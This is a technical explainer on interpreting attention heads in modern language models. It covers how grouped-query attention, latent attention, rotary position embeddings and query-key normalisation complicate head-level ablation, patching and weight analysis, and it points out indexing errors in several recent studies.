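A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token attends to all the earlier ones. The software stores the keys and values of those earlier tokens in memory, called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. For one layer with $N$ tokens and $H$ heads of width $d_h$, the cache holds $2NHd_h$ numbers, or only $2NGd_h$ if the heads share $G$ sets of keys and values (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026, *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*).

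Multi-head attention, the GPT-2 design, has $G = H$. Multi-query attention has $G = 1$, so all heads in a layer share one set of key and value weights. Grouped-query attention lies in between, and each of its $G$ sets is a KV head. Sharing mainly saves memory, because every query head still scores every earlier position. Serret and colleagues call grouped-query attention "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models.

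Mistral-Small-24B, a typical case, has 40 layers, each with 32 query heads of width 128 and 8 KV heads (O'Desky, 2026, *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*). That makes 1,280 query heads and 320 KV heads in total, with four query heads sharing each KV head. The model caches 81,920 numbers per token, compared with 327,680 if each query head had its own keys and values. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 32,000-token text takes about 5.2 gigabytes instead of 21.

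### What each head still has to itself

Number the heads in a layer from 0, as code does. In Mistral-Small-24B, query heads 0 to 3 use KV head 0, query heads 4 to 7 use KV head 1, and so on. Write $g(h)$ for the KV head that query head $h$ uses. Leaving out the position encoding, the attention score and the head's write to the residual stream are

$$s_{ij}^{h} = \frac{(W_Q^{h} x_i)^{\top}(W_K^{g(h)} x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{h}\,W_O^{h} W_V^{g(h)}\,x_j$$

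Query heads in the same group share only their key and value matrices. Each head still has its own attention pattern and its own block of the output matrix. *PeekKV* (2026), which proposes a way to shrink the cache, notes that the attention block's output still splits exactly into one contribution per query head. Direct logit attribution by head therefore works as it does in GPT-2.

The activations differ in how many heads they serve:

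| Activation in one layer | Number per position | Query heads that a change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 32 | 1 |
| Key | 8 | 4 |
| Value | 8 | 4 |
| Attention pattern | 32 | 1 |
| Head output before the output projection | 32 | 1 |

An analyst can read one head's attention pattern, or ablate its output before the output projection, without changing the other heads that share its keys and values. But patching a key makes all four heads that share it recompute their patterns. Because attention weights sum to one, each head's attention to every position may change, including positions whose keys stayed the same.

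Ablating a value vector doesn't change that layer's attention patterns, but it removes the vector's contribution to the outputs of four query heads, and the four effects can cancel. Suppose a value vector adds 1.8 to the margin of the right answer through query head 4, subtracts 1.2 through head 5, adds nothing through head 6 and adds 0.1 through head 7. Zeroing the vector lowers the margin by 0.7, counting only direct effects. An analyst who attributes the whole change to head 4 will underestimate that head's contribution by more than half.

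### Comparing heads by their weights

Every query head still has a QK form and an OV map, so a script can compute 1,280 of each for Mistral-Small-24B. These matrices are not independent, because the four OV maps in a group share the same $W_V$, which reduces a stream vector of 5,120 numbers to a value vector of 128. All four heads therefore read from the same 128-dimensional subspace of the stream.

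Sharing keys and values affects any study that groups heads by what they read. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space overlap by 2.5% on average, while those of two heads in the same group overlap by 100%, regardless of the heads' function. A clustering algorithm would find eight clusters of heads per layer, matching the groups the model's designers chose. On the value side, the heads' separate learning is in $W_O$, so the informative comparison within a group is between output blocks. This comparison is easier than in GPT-2 because all four blocks take the same value vector as input and so use the same coordinates.

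O'Desky analysed the QK forms of 9,512 heads in 14 models, including all 1,280 from Mistral-Small-24B. O'Desky proves that when a form is split into symmetric and antisymmetric parts, the symmetric part has equally many positive and negative eigenvalues, under a mild condition on the head's query and key matrices. The condition concerns one head at a time, so sharing keys does not affect the theorem. O'Desky also reports that the positive and negative eigenvalues nearly mirror each other in 53.8% of the Mistral heads, against 34.0% in the smallest GPT-2. Statistics like these describe the heads correctly, but the 1,280 Mistral forms contain only 320 different key matrices, so a margin of error that treats the forms as independent samples could be too narrow.

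### Cutting the key matrix into the wrong pieces

Model files usually store a layer's key weights as one large matrix, and code written for GPT-2 cuts that matrix into one block per query head. This is wrong for grouped-query attention because the key and value matrices are narrower than the query matrix. *HydraHead* (2026) gives their width as the query matrix's width multiplied by the ratio of KV heads to query heads. In Mistral-Small-24B, which has 32 query heads and 8 KV heads, the key matrix produces 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers per position. Cutting it into 32 blocks gives each query head 32 numbers instead of 128.

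If the script then multiplies a query block by a key block to get a QK form, it fails because the widths do not match. A script that only sets a block to zero runs without an error. Block 5 is a quarter of KV head 1, so zeroing it removes a quarter of the key coordinates for query heads 4 to 7. This may well change the model's behaviour, and the analyst may report the change as the effect of ablating head 5. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) gives the correct indexing for T5Gemma2, another grouped model. It splits the matrix into one block per KV head, then matches each query head to the block for its group.

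### Giving each head its own copy

The usual fix is to copy the shared keys and values until every query head has its own set. The copies start out identical, so the model computes the same function as before. TransformerLens' code listing *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) shows that the library stores the key and value weights once per KV head, but returns an expanded version with one entry per query head when an analyst asks for `W_K` or `W_V`. By default, the hooks for key and value activations carry one entry per KV head, and the library makes the copies only afterwards, when it computes scores and outputs. The option `ungroup_grouped_query_attention` makes the copies earlier, so that the hooks carry one entry per query head.

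The default can cause two silent errors. On Mistral-Small-24B, `W_K` has 32 entries but the key hook has 8. A script that edits entry 5 of the hook to change query head 5 will instead change KV head 5, which affects query heads 20 to 23. The script fails visibly only for entry 8 and above. An analyst may also try to ablate a head by setting its entry in `W_K` to zero. That entry belongs to a temporary copy, so the model does not change and the measured effect is exactly zero.

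Path patching often requires a separate input for each head, so that a change reaches only one head. In the grouped version, the query weights accept 32 separate inputs per layer, but the key and value weights accept only eight, and supplying 32 to them raises an error. Turning on the ungrouping option lets the key and value weights accept 32 as well.

Ungrouping also lets an analyst give query head 5 a key from another prompt while heads 4, 6 and 7 keep the original one. No prompt or edit to the key weights can put the original model into that state. The experiment can therefore show which of the four heads carries the effect of a key, but not what happens when the key changes in the deployed model. Likewise, a circuit that includes a connection into the key of head 5 but leaves out the same connection into the keys of heads 4, 6 and 7 exists only in the ungrouped copy.

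For attribution patching, the two versions have a simple relation. If $k$ is a shared key and $k^{h}$ are its copies, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial k} = \sum_{h\,:\,g(h)=g} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial k^{h}}$$

The estimated effects of patching the four copies therefore add up exactly to the estimate for the shared key. The effects of real patches may not add up, because later layers respond to the four changes together. To check the code, an analyst can patch all four copies with the same vector. This must give the same result as patching the shared key with that vector.

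### Do heads in a group do the same job?

If heads in a group had the same role, an analyst could study 320 groups instead of 1,280 heads and lose little. Much of the group-level work comes from research on cache compression, which uses groups for a practical reason. *PeekKV* explains that the software can free the memory held by a cached key and value only when every query head in the group has discarded them.

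*Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) separates heads that need the whole text from heads that need only a window of recent tokens. It scores each query head using its own query weights and the shared key weights, averages the scores over the group, and gives all heads in the group the same label. *LouisKV* (2025) chooses which parts of the cache to fetch by averaging attention weights over the group. Such averages can hide a specialised head, so a group's label is weak evidence about any single head in it. For example, if one head in four gives a cache entry a weight of 0.8 and the other three give it zero, the entry averages 0.2 and ranks below an entry that gets 0.25 from all four.

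One can approach the question from the other side by taking a model with separate keys and values and making its heads share. *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024) did this with Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, reducing it to 8 KV heads per layer. It compared merging adjacent heads with merging heads whose keys or values were similar, measuring similarity either by cosine or by distance. The average benchmark scores after further training were:

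| Version | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent heads | 68.38 | 68.54 |
| Heads with similar keys | 67.29 | 65.99 |
| Heads with similar values | 68.33 | 68.53 |

The original model scored 71.37, and a version merged without first aligning the heads scored 64.99. Grouping similar heads worked no better than grouping neighbouring ones, and grouping heads by their keys made the result worse. Heads apparently do not have to be alike to share a KV head. However, the heads in this experiment learned separately and shared only afterwards, and heads that share from the start of training might develop differently.

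*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) studies models trained with shared keys and values. It scores heads by how much they contribute to retrieving information from a text when the question does not repeat the text's wording. It notes that scores within a group are correlated because the heads use identical keys and values. In each of six models, the ten highest-scoring combinations of layer and group included 6 to 8 different group numbers. Chance alone would give about 5.9 in models with 8 groups per layer and 7.6 in models with 16.

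That count shows that no group number is special across layers, as expected, because group 3 in one layer shares no weights with group 3 in another. It doesn't show whether heads within a group do the same job. A direct test would ablate each query head's output separately and compare the effects within a layer. With 32 heads in 8 groups, 48 pairs of heads share keys and values and 448 pairs do not. If the effects were no more alike within the 48 pairs than within the rest, treating the group as the unit would discard real differences. An analyst could also ablate whole groups and compare the damage with that from ablating four heads from different groups in the same layer.

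### Per-head ablation in recent studies

Studies of newer models still commonly report results for single heads. Whether sharing affects those results depends on where the ablation acts.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched for circuits in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models and ablated them by setting the activations of their components to zero. The components were MLP blocks and query heads, 1,188 in total in Qwen3-4B. Query heads are still well-defined units when they share keys and values, because each head's output can be zeroed separately. Ablating a task's own circuit hurt that task hardly more than ablating another task's circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one of their two search methods. Sharing is unlikely to explain this result, because the circuits overlapped mostly in their MLP blocks. With the same search method,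 MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models.

The case is less clear in *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025), which looked for heads that become active when training teaches a model to reason. The study ablated 5 to 10 heads at a time in models from the Qwen family. The paper describes this both as zeroing the heads' outputs and as setting the "value" of the heads to zero. In GPT-2, zeroing a head's output is equivalent to zeroing its value vectors at every position, apart from bias terms. In a grouped model, zeroing value vectors would disable every head in the group. This difference affects how to interpret the paper's largest effect. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ablating heads identified on a trivia task reduced the scores on all four reasoning benchmarks to zero, including one where the intact model scored 66.2. That would be striking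 if only five to ten query heads were removed, but less surprising if several whole groups were. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the same kind of ablation changed scores by less than 11 points and raised two of them.

In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) describe an ablation procedure that does not fit their main model. They studied how models keep track of left and right turns in a text, mostly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 784 query heads. They found important heads by path patching, replacing one head's activation at a time, then checked them by multiplying each head's block of the query, key, value and output matrices by a very small number. In their appendix, they divide all four matrices into as many blocks as there are attention heads and do not mention shared keys.

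*Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) reports that 28 query heads share 4 KV heads in each layer of this model. The appendix calls for 28 key blocks of width 128, but the key matrix is 512 wide and contains only four. Code that cuts the matrix into 28 equal parts would stop with an error, since 512 is not divisible by 28. Code that takes columns starting at 128 times the head's number would run without an error. For query head 2, it would shrink KV head 2, which serves query heads 14 to 20. For query heads 4 to 27, it would select an empty range and leave the keys and values unchanged.

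The damage to the conclusions may be limited. Shrinking the output block is enough to remove the intended head, so for most heads such code would happen to give the right result. When Yang and colleagues ablated a single head in layer 27, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 65.78% to 40.73%. That drop measures the effect of the one head if the code left the shared weights alone, but the combined effect of seven heads if it shrank the KV head that serves it. The path patching results do not depend on how the code cuts the weights.

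They also trained only the 32 most important heads and froze the others, which raised accuracy on their task from 48.7% to 78.7%. But in this model, training one head's keys or values also changes those of six other heads. The reported 0.06 billion trained parameters matches the 58.7 million expected if each of the 32 heads had four full matrices of its own. The true number would be lower if any of those heads shared a KV head. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*, which also trains selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, avoids this mistake by counting each KV head once. It finds a query head's KV head by dividing the query head's number by seven and rounding down.

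### Stronger forms of sharing

Multi-head latent attention, a design from the company DeepSeek that Serret and colleagues find in several recent models, shares a compressed vector instead of finished keys and values. Each layer computes a short vector $c_j$ for position $j$, and every head rebuilds its own key and value from it:

$$c_j = W_D\,x_j, \qquad k_j^{h} = W_{UK}^{h}\,c_j, \qquad v_j^{h} = W_{UV}^{h}\,c_j$$

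The cache needs to hold only $c_j$ and a small extra key that rotary embeddings require for position. Apart from that extra key, each head has its own QK form, built from $W_Q^{h}$, $W_{UK}^{h}$ and $W_D$, and its own OV map, $W_O^{h} W_{UV}^{h} W_D$. Patching a rebuilt key changes one head, as in GPT-2, but patching $c_j$ changes the keys and values of every head in the layer, so it can alter both where the heads attend and what they write. The problem of comparing heads by what they read extends to the whole layer, since all of them read the residual stream through the same $W_D$.

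The rebuilt keys may not even exist while the model runs. A query's product with a rebuilt key can be rearranged as

$$(q^{h})^{\top}\big(W_{UK}^{h}\,c_j\big) = \big((W_{UK}^{h})^{\top} q^{h}\big)^{\top} c_j$$

so efficient code can transform the query once and compare it directly with the cached vectors. *Retrieval from Within* uses the same rearrangement in T5Gemma2, where it allows all heads to search one pool of stored vectors. A tool that looks for a key activation in such code finds none, and the analyst has to compute it from $c_j$ or switch to a slower implementation.

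Other models share keys and values across layers. If layer $l+1$ reuses those of layer $l$, its heads compute their queries from $x^{l}$, but their keys and values come from $x^{l-1}$, the residual stream before layer $l$ adds its output. A head in layer $l$ can then influence the queries of layer $l+1$ but not its keys or values. An induction head in GPT-2 can rely on a previous-token head in the layer just below it. With reuse, an induction head in layer $l+1$ has to rely on a previous-token head below layer $l$.

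A circuit search that assumes the GPT-2 layout would still score connections from layer $l$ into the keys and values that layer $l+1$ reuses, although those connections don't exist. It would make a similar mistake in a parallel block. Direct calculations from the weights can go wrong too. The OV map of a head in layer $l+1$ is its own $W_O$ times the $W_V$ of layer $l$, and it applies to $x^{l-1}$. Applying it to $x^{l}$ gives a vector that has the right shape but isn't what the head writes.

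## Rotary position embeddings: attention scores that depend on distance

GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream, and every head gets its position information from the residual stream. Models with rotary position embeddings (RoPE) add no such vector. Instead, each head rotates its queries and keys by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. The attention score then depends on the distance between two tokens, so the head has a different QK form for each distance.

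### One QK form for each distance

RoPE splits a head's query and key vectors into pairs of coordinates. At position $i$, it turns pair $m$ through the angle $i\theta_m$, where $\theta_m$ is the pair's speed in radians per token. Write $R(i)$ for the matrix that performs all these rotations at once. The score with which position $i$ attends to position $j$ becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R(i)W_Q x_i)^{\top}(R(j)W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}R(j-i)W_K\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

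The second step works because the transpose of a rotation is the reverse rotation, so turning back by $i$ steps and forward by $j$ steps leaves a turn of $j-i$ steps. The absolute positions cancel, but the matrix in the middle, $W_Q^{\top}R(j-i)W_K$, still changes with the distance.

Take a single pair in which the query and the key are both (1, 0). Their product after rotation, before the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, is the cosine of the speed times the distance:

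| Distance in tokens | 1 radian per token | 0.01 radian per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 314 | 0.99 | −1.00 |

The fast pair reverses sign within three tokens, while the slow pair barely changes over a sentence. A real head has pairs that rotate at many speeds. In the original design, the first pair rotates at 1 radian per token, and each later pair is slower than the one before it by a constant factor. In a head of width 128, the fastest pair completes a turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000.

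The full score is a sum over pairs. If $\varphi_m$ is the angle from the query to the key in pair $m$ before rotation, then at distance $p$ the pair contributes

$$\lVert q_m\rVert\,\lVert k_m\rVert\,\cos(\varphi_m - \theta_m p)$$

RoPE lets analysts study which rotation speeds a head relies on, a breakdown that GPT-2 doesn't offer. Bento (2026) points out in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* that without rotation, one can multiply $W_K$ by any invertible matrix and compensate in $W_Q$ without changing the QK form. Individual query and key coordinates then have no meaning of their own. Under RoPE, only a rotation and a rescaling within each pair leave all the QK forms unchanged, so each pair remains distinct and keeps its own rotation speed.

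### What changes for an analyst

Standard RoPE affects only the attention scores. Once the softmax has turned them into attention weights, the head applies the same OV map at every distance. The logit lens, direct logit attribution, ablation of head outputs, and attribution graphs, which hold the attention patterns fixed, all work as they do in GPT-2. RoPE causes difficulties when an analyst tries to explain where a head attends.

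Any such explanation from the weights alone requires choosing a distance. For example, Elhage and colleagues' measure of how strongly heads build on one another includes the later head's QK form, so it gives one number for each pair of heads in GPT-2 but a separate number for each distance under RoPE.

RoPE models also have no position vectors for an analyst to test. In GPT-2's first layer, by contrast, the attention score splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position (O'Desky writes out this expansion). Applying the QK form to the position vectors alone can therefore reveal a head that favours the previous token regardless of the text. If a RoPE model's queries and keys have bias vectors $b_Q$ and $b_K$, as in Pythia, the score does contain a purely positional term, $b_Q^{\top}R(j-i)\,b_K$, but an analyst who works only with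 $W_Q$ and $W_K$ will miss it.

Patching across positions also has a different effect in a RoPE model. If a researcher copies a stream vector from position 7 of one prompt to position 10 of another, the copied vector still contains the position vector for 7 in GPT-2, but the heads in a RoPE model treat it as a vector at position 10.

Queries and keys exist in two versions, before and after rotation, and a hook has to specify which one it returns. Copying a key from position 7 to position 10 before rotation is harmless, because the model then applies the angle for position 10. A key copied after rotation keeps the angle for position 7, so the model scores it against a query at position 10 as if the two were three tokens apart. In the fast pair above, this gives −0.99 instead of 1, and the code runs without raising an error.

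Rotation also changes the average key across positions. If a key's fast pair is (1, 0) at each of 2,048 positions, its average before rotation is (1, 0). After rotation, the vectors point in all directions around the circle, and their average has a length of at most about 0.001. Replacing rotated keys with their average therefore sets the fast pairs almost to zero, while the slowest pairs keep much of their value.

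An analyst can check whether a hook returns keys from before or after rotation by running a text in which one token occurs twice and comparing its two keys in the first layer. The residual stream at that point holds only the token embedding, so the two keys are identical before rotation. After rotation, they have the same length but point in different directions.

### Analysing only distance zero

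The simplest repair is to set the distance to zero, which removes the rotation and leaves $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, the same expression as in GPT-2. O'Desky does this in the study of 9,512 heads discussed above. Only 1,328 of those heads use RoPE, 48 in Pythia-70M and 1,280 in Mistral-Small-24B. The matrix applies at every distance for a GPT-2 head, but for a Mistral head it gives the exact score only when a token attends to itself.

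Few heads attend mainly to the current token. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) found that only 0.6% of heads in Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B place at least 40% of their attention on the current token. Both models use RoPE.

The QK form at distance zero can misrepresent how a head behaves at other distances. Suppose a head has one pair that turns by 1 radian per token, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both the identity matrix. At distance zero, the QK form is the identity, so similar vectors get high scores, but at distance 3 it is close to minus the identity, so they get low scores. O'Desky classifies heads by whether positive or negative eigenvalues dominate the symmetric part of the form, so this head would move from the positive class to the negative one within three tokens. In Mistral-Small-24B,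 positive eigenvalues dominate in 36.8% of heads and negative ones in 9.5%, with the rest close to balance.

Some results hold at all distances. One is O'Desky's theorem that the symmetric part has equally many positive and negative eigenvalues, because rotating the queries doesn't affect the condition the theorem requires. The sizes of those eigenvalues can still change with distance.

### A separate matrix for each distance

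The exact solution is to compute $W_Q^{\top}R(j-i)W_K$ for every distance of interest. This is easy for a single prompt and a single head, but requires 1.28 million matrices for all 1,280 heads of Mistral-Small-24B and a text of 1,000 tokens.

To reduce the work, Bento samples only distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the context length (the longest text the model accepts), on the grounds that the speeds of the pairs are also spaced by a constant factor. This is reasonable for an average over distances but can miss a peak. For example, the fast pair in the table above has a score of 0.96 at distance 6, which this sampling skips, but −0.65 at distance 4 and −0.15 at distance 8.

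### Moving the rotation into the stream vectors

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a circuit-tracing method for finding out why a head attends from one particular token to another. ACC++ replaces an earlier version, ACC, and avoids the extra position-specific matrices that ACC used.

ACC++ uses singular value decomposition to write a head's QK matrix as a sum of terms, each pairing one direction on the query side with one on the key side. The method projects the output of every earlier component onto each direction and estimates how much each projection contributes to the attention weight. It then removes the largest contributions until the weight falls below a threshold. In the main experiment, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight each token would get under uniform attention. The removed contributions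 become edges in a circuit, and the method repeats the process on the heads they came from.

All this is much easier with one matrix per head, so ACC++ moves the rotation into the stream vectors:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(M_i x_i)^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,(N_j x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad M_i = W_Q^{+}R(i)W_Q, \qquad N_j = W_K^{+}R(j)W_K$$

Here $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W_Q$, which maps any query to the shortest stream vector that produces it. Applying $W_Q$ to $M_i x_i$ therefore gives $R(i)W_Q x_i$, the rotated query that the model uses. The same method works for keys. The transformations are linear, so one can still split a stream vector into the outputs of earlier components and treat each separately.

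The formula requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to have full rank, since otherwise some rotated queries or keys would correspond to no stream vector. They also need to be well-conditioned, because the pseudo-inverse magnifies rounding errors when the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest is high. Franco and colleagues measured this ratio in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B and found it below 1,000 in every case, usually far below. At a ratio of 1,000, the calculation can lose about three significant digits. Single-precision numbers have about seven, so the calculation is safe at that precision, but it might not be in the 16-bit formats people often use to run large models. The ratio would need checking for each new model.

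The dependence on position remains, because a fixed singular direction now acts on $M_i x_i$ and so corresponds to a different direction in the actual stream at every position. The two transformations also depend on the tokens' absolute positions, not just the distance between them, so moving both tokens by the same number of positions does not affect the score but can change how it divides among the singular directions.

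Suppose a head has one pair of dimensions, with $W_Q = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and $W_K$ equal to the identity, and the query and key are both (1, 0) before rotation. Without rotation, the first singular direction accounts for the whole score of 1. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees leaves the score at 1, but the second direction then accounts for all of it. An analyst who compares ACC++ circuits from two prompts should therefore check that the relevant tokens are in the same positions.

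Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the right answer is "Mary". In Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit had 688 components and 7,086 edges under ACC, but only 87 components and 215 edges under ACC++. The single matrix is probably not the main reason for this reduction, because circuits also shrank in GPT-2 small, which has no rotation. ACC++ also tests each combination of component and direction separately and takes the softmax into account, whereas ACC used a linear approximation.

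They then had a language model describe what each edge carried, and checked whether the description fitted the texts where the edge was strongest better than it fitted random texts. It did for 63% of edges in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The two models with lower figures use RoPE, so one singular direction corresponds to different stream directions at different positions. That could make descriptions harder to find, but the models also differ in size and training, and the study did not separate these causes.

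### How trained heads use fast and slow pairs

Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, studied which rotation speeds attention heads use, mainly in the small language model Phi-1. Phi-1 has 16 rotating pairs per head, numbered from 0 (fastest) to 15, and accepts texts of up to 2,048 tokens. For each pair, Jonasson averaged the unrotated queries and keys over a text and calculated how the product of the two averages changes with distance.

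Fast-rotating pairs help heads attend to specific nearby positions. Pair 0 turns by 1 radian per token. In the heads where this pair is largest, the key is about 1 radian ahead of the query before rotation, so the score peaks at the previous token.

Slow pairs contain most of the unusually large values. Jonasson calls many of them rotary offset features, where "feature" means a rotary pair and not a direction found by a sparse autoencoder. By definition, the contribution of such a pair at every distance up to the context length $p_{\max}$ is lower than at distance zero. This puts two limits on the pair. It must not complete a full turn within the context, or its contribution would return to the starting value, so $\theta < 2\pi/p_{\max}$. The starting angle from query to key must also satisfy

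$$\varphi > \pi + \frac{p_{\max}\,\theta}{2}$$

If the angle starts above $\pi$, the contribution falls as the query turns, reaches its minimum when query and key point in opposite directions, and then rises. It returns to its starting value after a turn of $2\varphi - 2\pi$, and the query must not turn that far within the context.

In Phi-1, the first limit rules out pairs 0 to 10. The largest average values do rise sharply between pairs 10 and 11, and most heads with large values in the slow pairs have angles above or close to the second limit. Jonasson also found rotary offset features in Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The limits depend on the context length, for which Jonasson used the maximum in each model's settings, so they would shift if a model had trained on shorter texts.

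One head in Phi-1 illustrates the purpose of these pairs. Its pair 12 contributes about −35 at distance zero, before the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$. This contribution is nearly constant up to a distance of about 50 tokens, and the softmax ignores a constant added to all scores. At longer distances, the faster pairs periodically line up again and would draw attention to remote tokens, but pair 12 keeps those scores low. Among more than 800 tokens, only the end-of-text marker and the first line break get a positive contribution from pair 12, because their keys point in roughly the same direction as the average query in that pair. They therefore receive much of the head's attention, a pattern known as an attention sink.

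Pair 12 has the largest queries and keys in this head, but it does almost nothing to distinguish one ordinary nearby token from another. Ranking pairs by size would therefore overstate its role in telling those tokens apart. Averaging can have the opposite problem and hide what a pair does, because the average key in pair 12 does not show the two sinks.

### Predicting a head's role from its weights

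Jonasson had to run the model to get queries and keys. Bento notes that earlier work on RoPE and head behaviour, such as *Round and Round We Go!* by Barbero and colleagues (2024), likewise relied heavily on data. Bento instead proposes a number that requires only the weights. It splits each QK form into the distance-zero form and a remainder,

$$P(\Delta) = W_Q^{\top}\big(R(\Delta) - I\big)W_K$$

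and compares their sizes, averaged over a set $D$ of sampled distances:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\Delta \in D}\frac{\lVert P(\Delta)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_Q^{\top}W_K\rVert_F^2}$$

If $\rho$ is zero, distance has no effect on the scores at any of the sampled distances. In a head with a single pair and identity matrices for $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the term for distance 3 is 3.98 if the pair turns by 1 radian per token and 0.0009 if it turns by 0.01 radians. A high $\rho$ means a head can respond to distance, but it may not do so on a given text.

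Bento compared $\rho$ with how strongly each head behaves as an induction head on repeated random sequences, in four models without query or key biases:

| Model | Rank correlation with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads lie within |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

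Induction heads need little information about distance because they match content that a head in an earlier layer has copied into the residual stream, and the match may be at any distance.

$\rho$ works well as a filter, because an analyst looking for induction heads can skip most of the model. It doesn't identify them, since even in TinyLlama most heads in the lowest 7% are not among the ten strongest. Bento tested only this one role, despite the paper's title. $\rho$ also omits bias terms and counts parts of the QK form that have no effect after the softmax because they add the same amount to every score.

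Bento also tried a practical use with YaRN, which slows some rotations so that a model can handle longer texts. Applying YaRN to all heads of Mistral-7B with a stretching factor of 4 raised perplexity on 512-token texts from 7.63 to 19.37. Applying it only to the half of the heads with the highest $\rho$ raised perplexity to 12.92. On 4,096-token texts, perplexity rose from 5.44 to 162.96 with all heads changed and to 130.34 with half changed. Changing fewer heads might do less damage whichever heads are chosen, so the result needs a comparison with a random half, which the paper doesn't include.

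### Partial rotation, unrotated layers and rescaled speeds

Many models rotate only some of each head's coordinates. Pythia-70M rotates 25% of them, Phi-1 32 out of 64, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 64 out of 192, with all heads in a layer sharing a single rotating key. The score then splits exactly into two parts:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\big(W_{Q,\text{rot}}^{\top}\,R(j-i)\,W_{K,\text{rot}} + W_{Q,\text{fix}}^{\top}\,W_{K,\text{fix}}\big)x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

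The fixed part has a single QK form for all distances, so an analyst can study it as in GPT-2. Some models also leave out rotation in certain layers. In those layers, the whole score has a single form, and position matters only because tokens cannot attend to later ones and because earlier layers may have written information about position into the residual stream.

Code that recalculates attention scores must rotate the right coordinates and pair them correctly. Jonasson notes that several layouts are in use. Phi-1 puts the rotating coordinates first and pairs each one in the first half of them with one in the second half. DeepSeek-V2-Lite puts them last and pairs neighbours. With the wrong layout, the code still returns plausible scores. Comparing them with the model's own scores reveals the mistake, but only at distances above zero, because at distance zero the rotations cancel under any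 layout.

Rescaling the speeds is harder to detect from the weights. YaRN leaves the fast pairs unchanged and slows the slow ones. Applying it doesn't require further training, so two models can have the same weight matrices but different attention patterns. Slowing a pair from 0.01 to 0.0025 radians per token raises its score at distance 100 in the earlier example from 0.54 to 0.97.

Changing the rotation speeds can have a large effect on a model. In *RoVE*, García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) trained a model with 354 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens. On texts of 2,048 tokens, its perplexity was 293.24 with the original speeds and 16.05 with YaRN. The distance-zero form $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ is identical in both cases, so an analysis based on it alone would find no difference. Analysts have to take the speeds from the model's settings, and their description of a head applies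 only to those settings.

A few models rotate values too. RoVE rotates each value according to its position, then rotates the head's output back according to the querying position. The OV map becomes $W_O R(j-i) W_V$, which depends on distance as the QK form does. García-Castellanos and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4 uses the same operation. Its keys and values share a compressed vector, so rotating the keys would otherwise put positional information into the values. In such models, anyone analyzing what a head copies also has to choose a distance. Methods that record the attention patterns and hold them fixed remain linear if they use the right map for each pair of tokens.

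### Normalised queries and keys

Some newer models, including the Qwen3 family, normalise each head's queries and keys before rotating them. With RMSNorm, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}\,\Gamma_Q\,R(j-i)\,\Gamma_K\,W_K\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}\;\sigma_Q(x_i)\,\sigma_K(x_j)}$$

where $\Gamma_Q$ and $\Gamma_K$ are diagonal matrices of learned scale factors, and $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the root mean squares of the unnormalised query and key. One can fold the learned factors into the weights, as with ordinary layer normalisation. The other two depend on the stream vectors, so the score is no longer bilinear, even at a fixed distance.

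The query's factor $\sigma_Q(x_i)$ is the same for every token that position $i$ can attend to, so it makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter but doesn't change the order of the scores. The key's factor varies between tokens and can change the order. Suppose the numerator is 6 for one token and 4 for another, and their keys have root mean squares of 3 and 1. Leaving out the factors common to both tokens, the scores are 2 and 4, so the head attends more to the second token although the QK form gives the first a higher value. Only the sign of each score is certain to match that of the QK form, because both factors are positive. O'Desky cites a study by Darveshi that fitted a statistical distribution to the eigenvalues of QK forms in Qwen3 models. Such a fit describes the weights correctly, but it can't by itself show which tokens a head attends to most.

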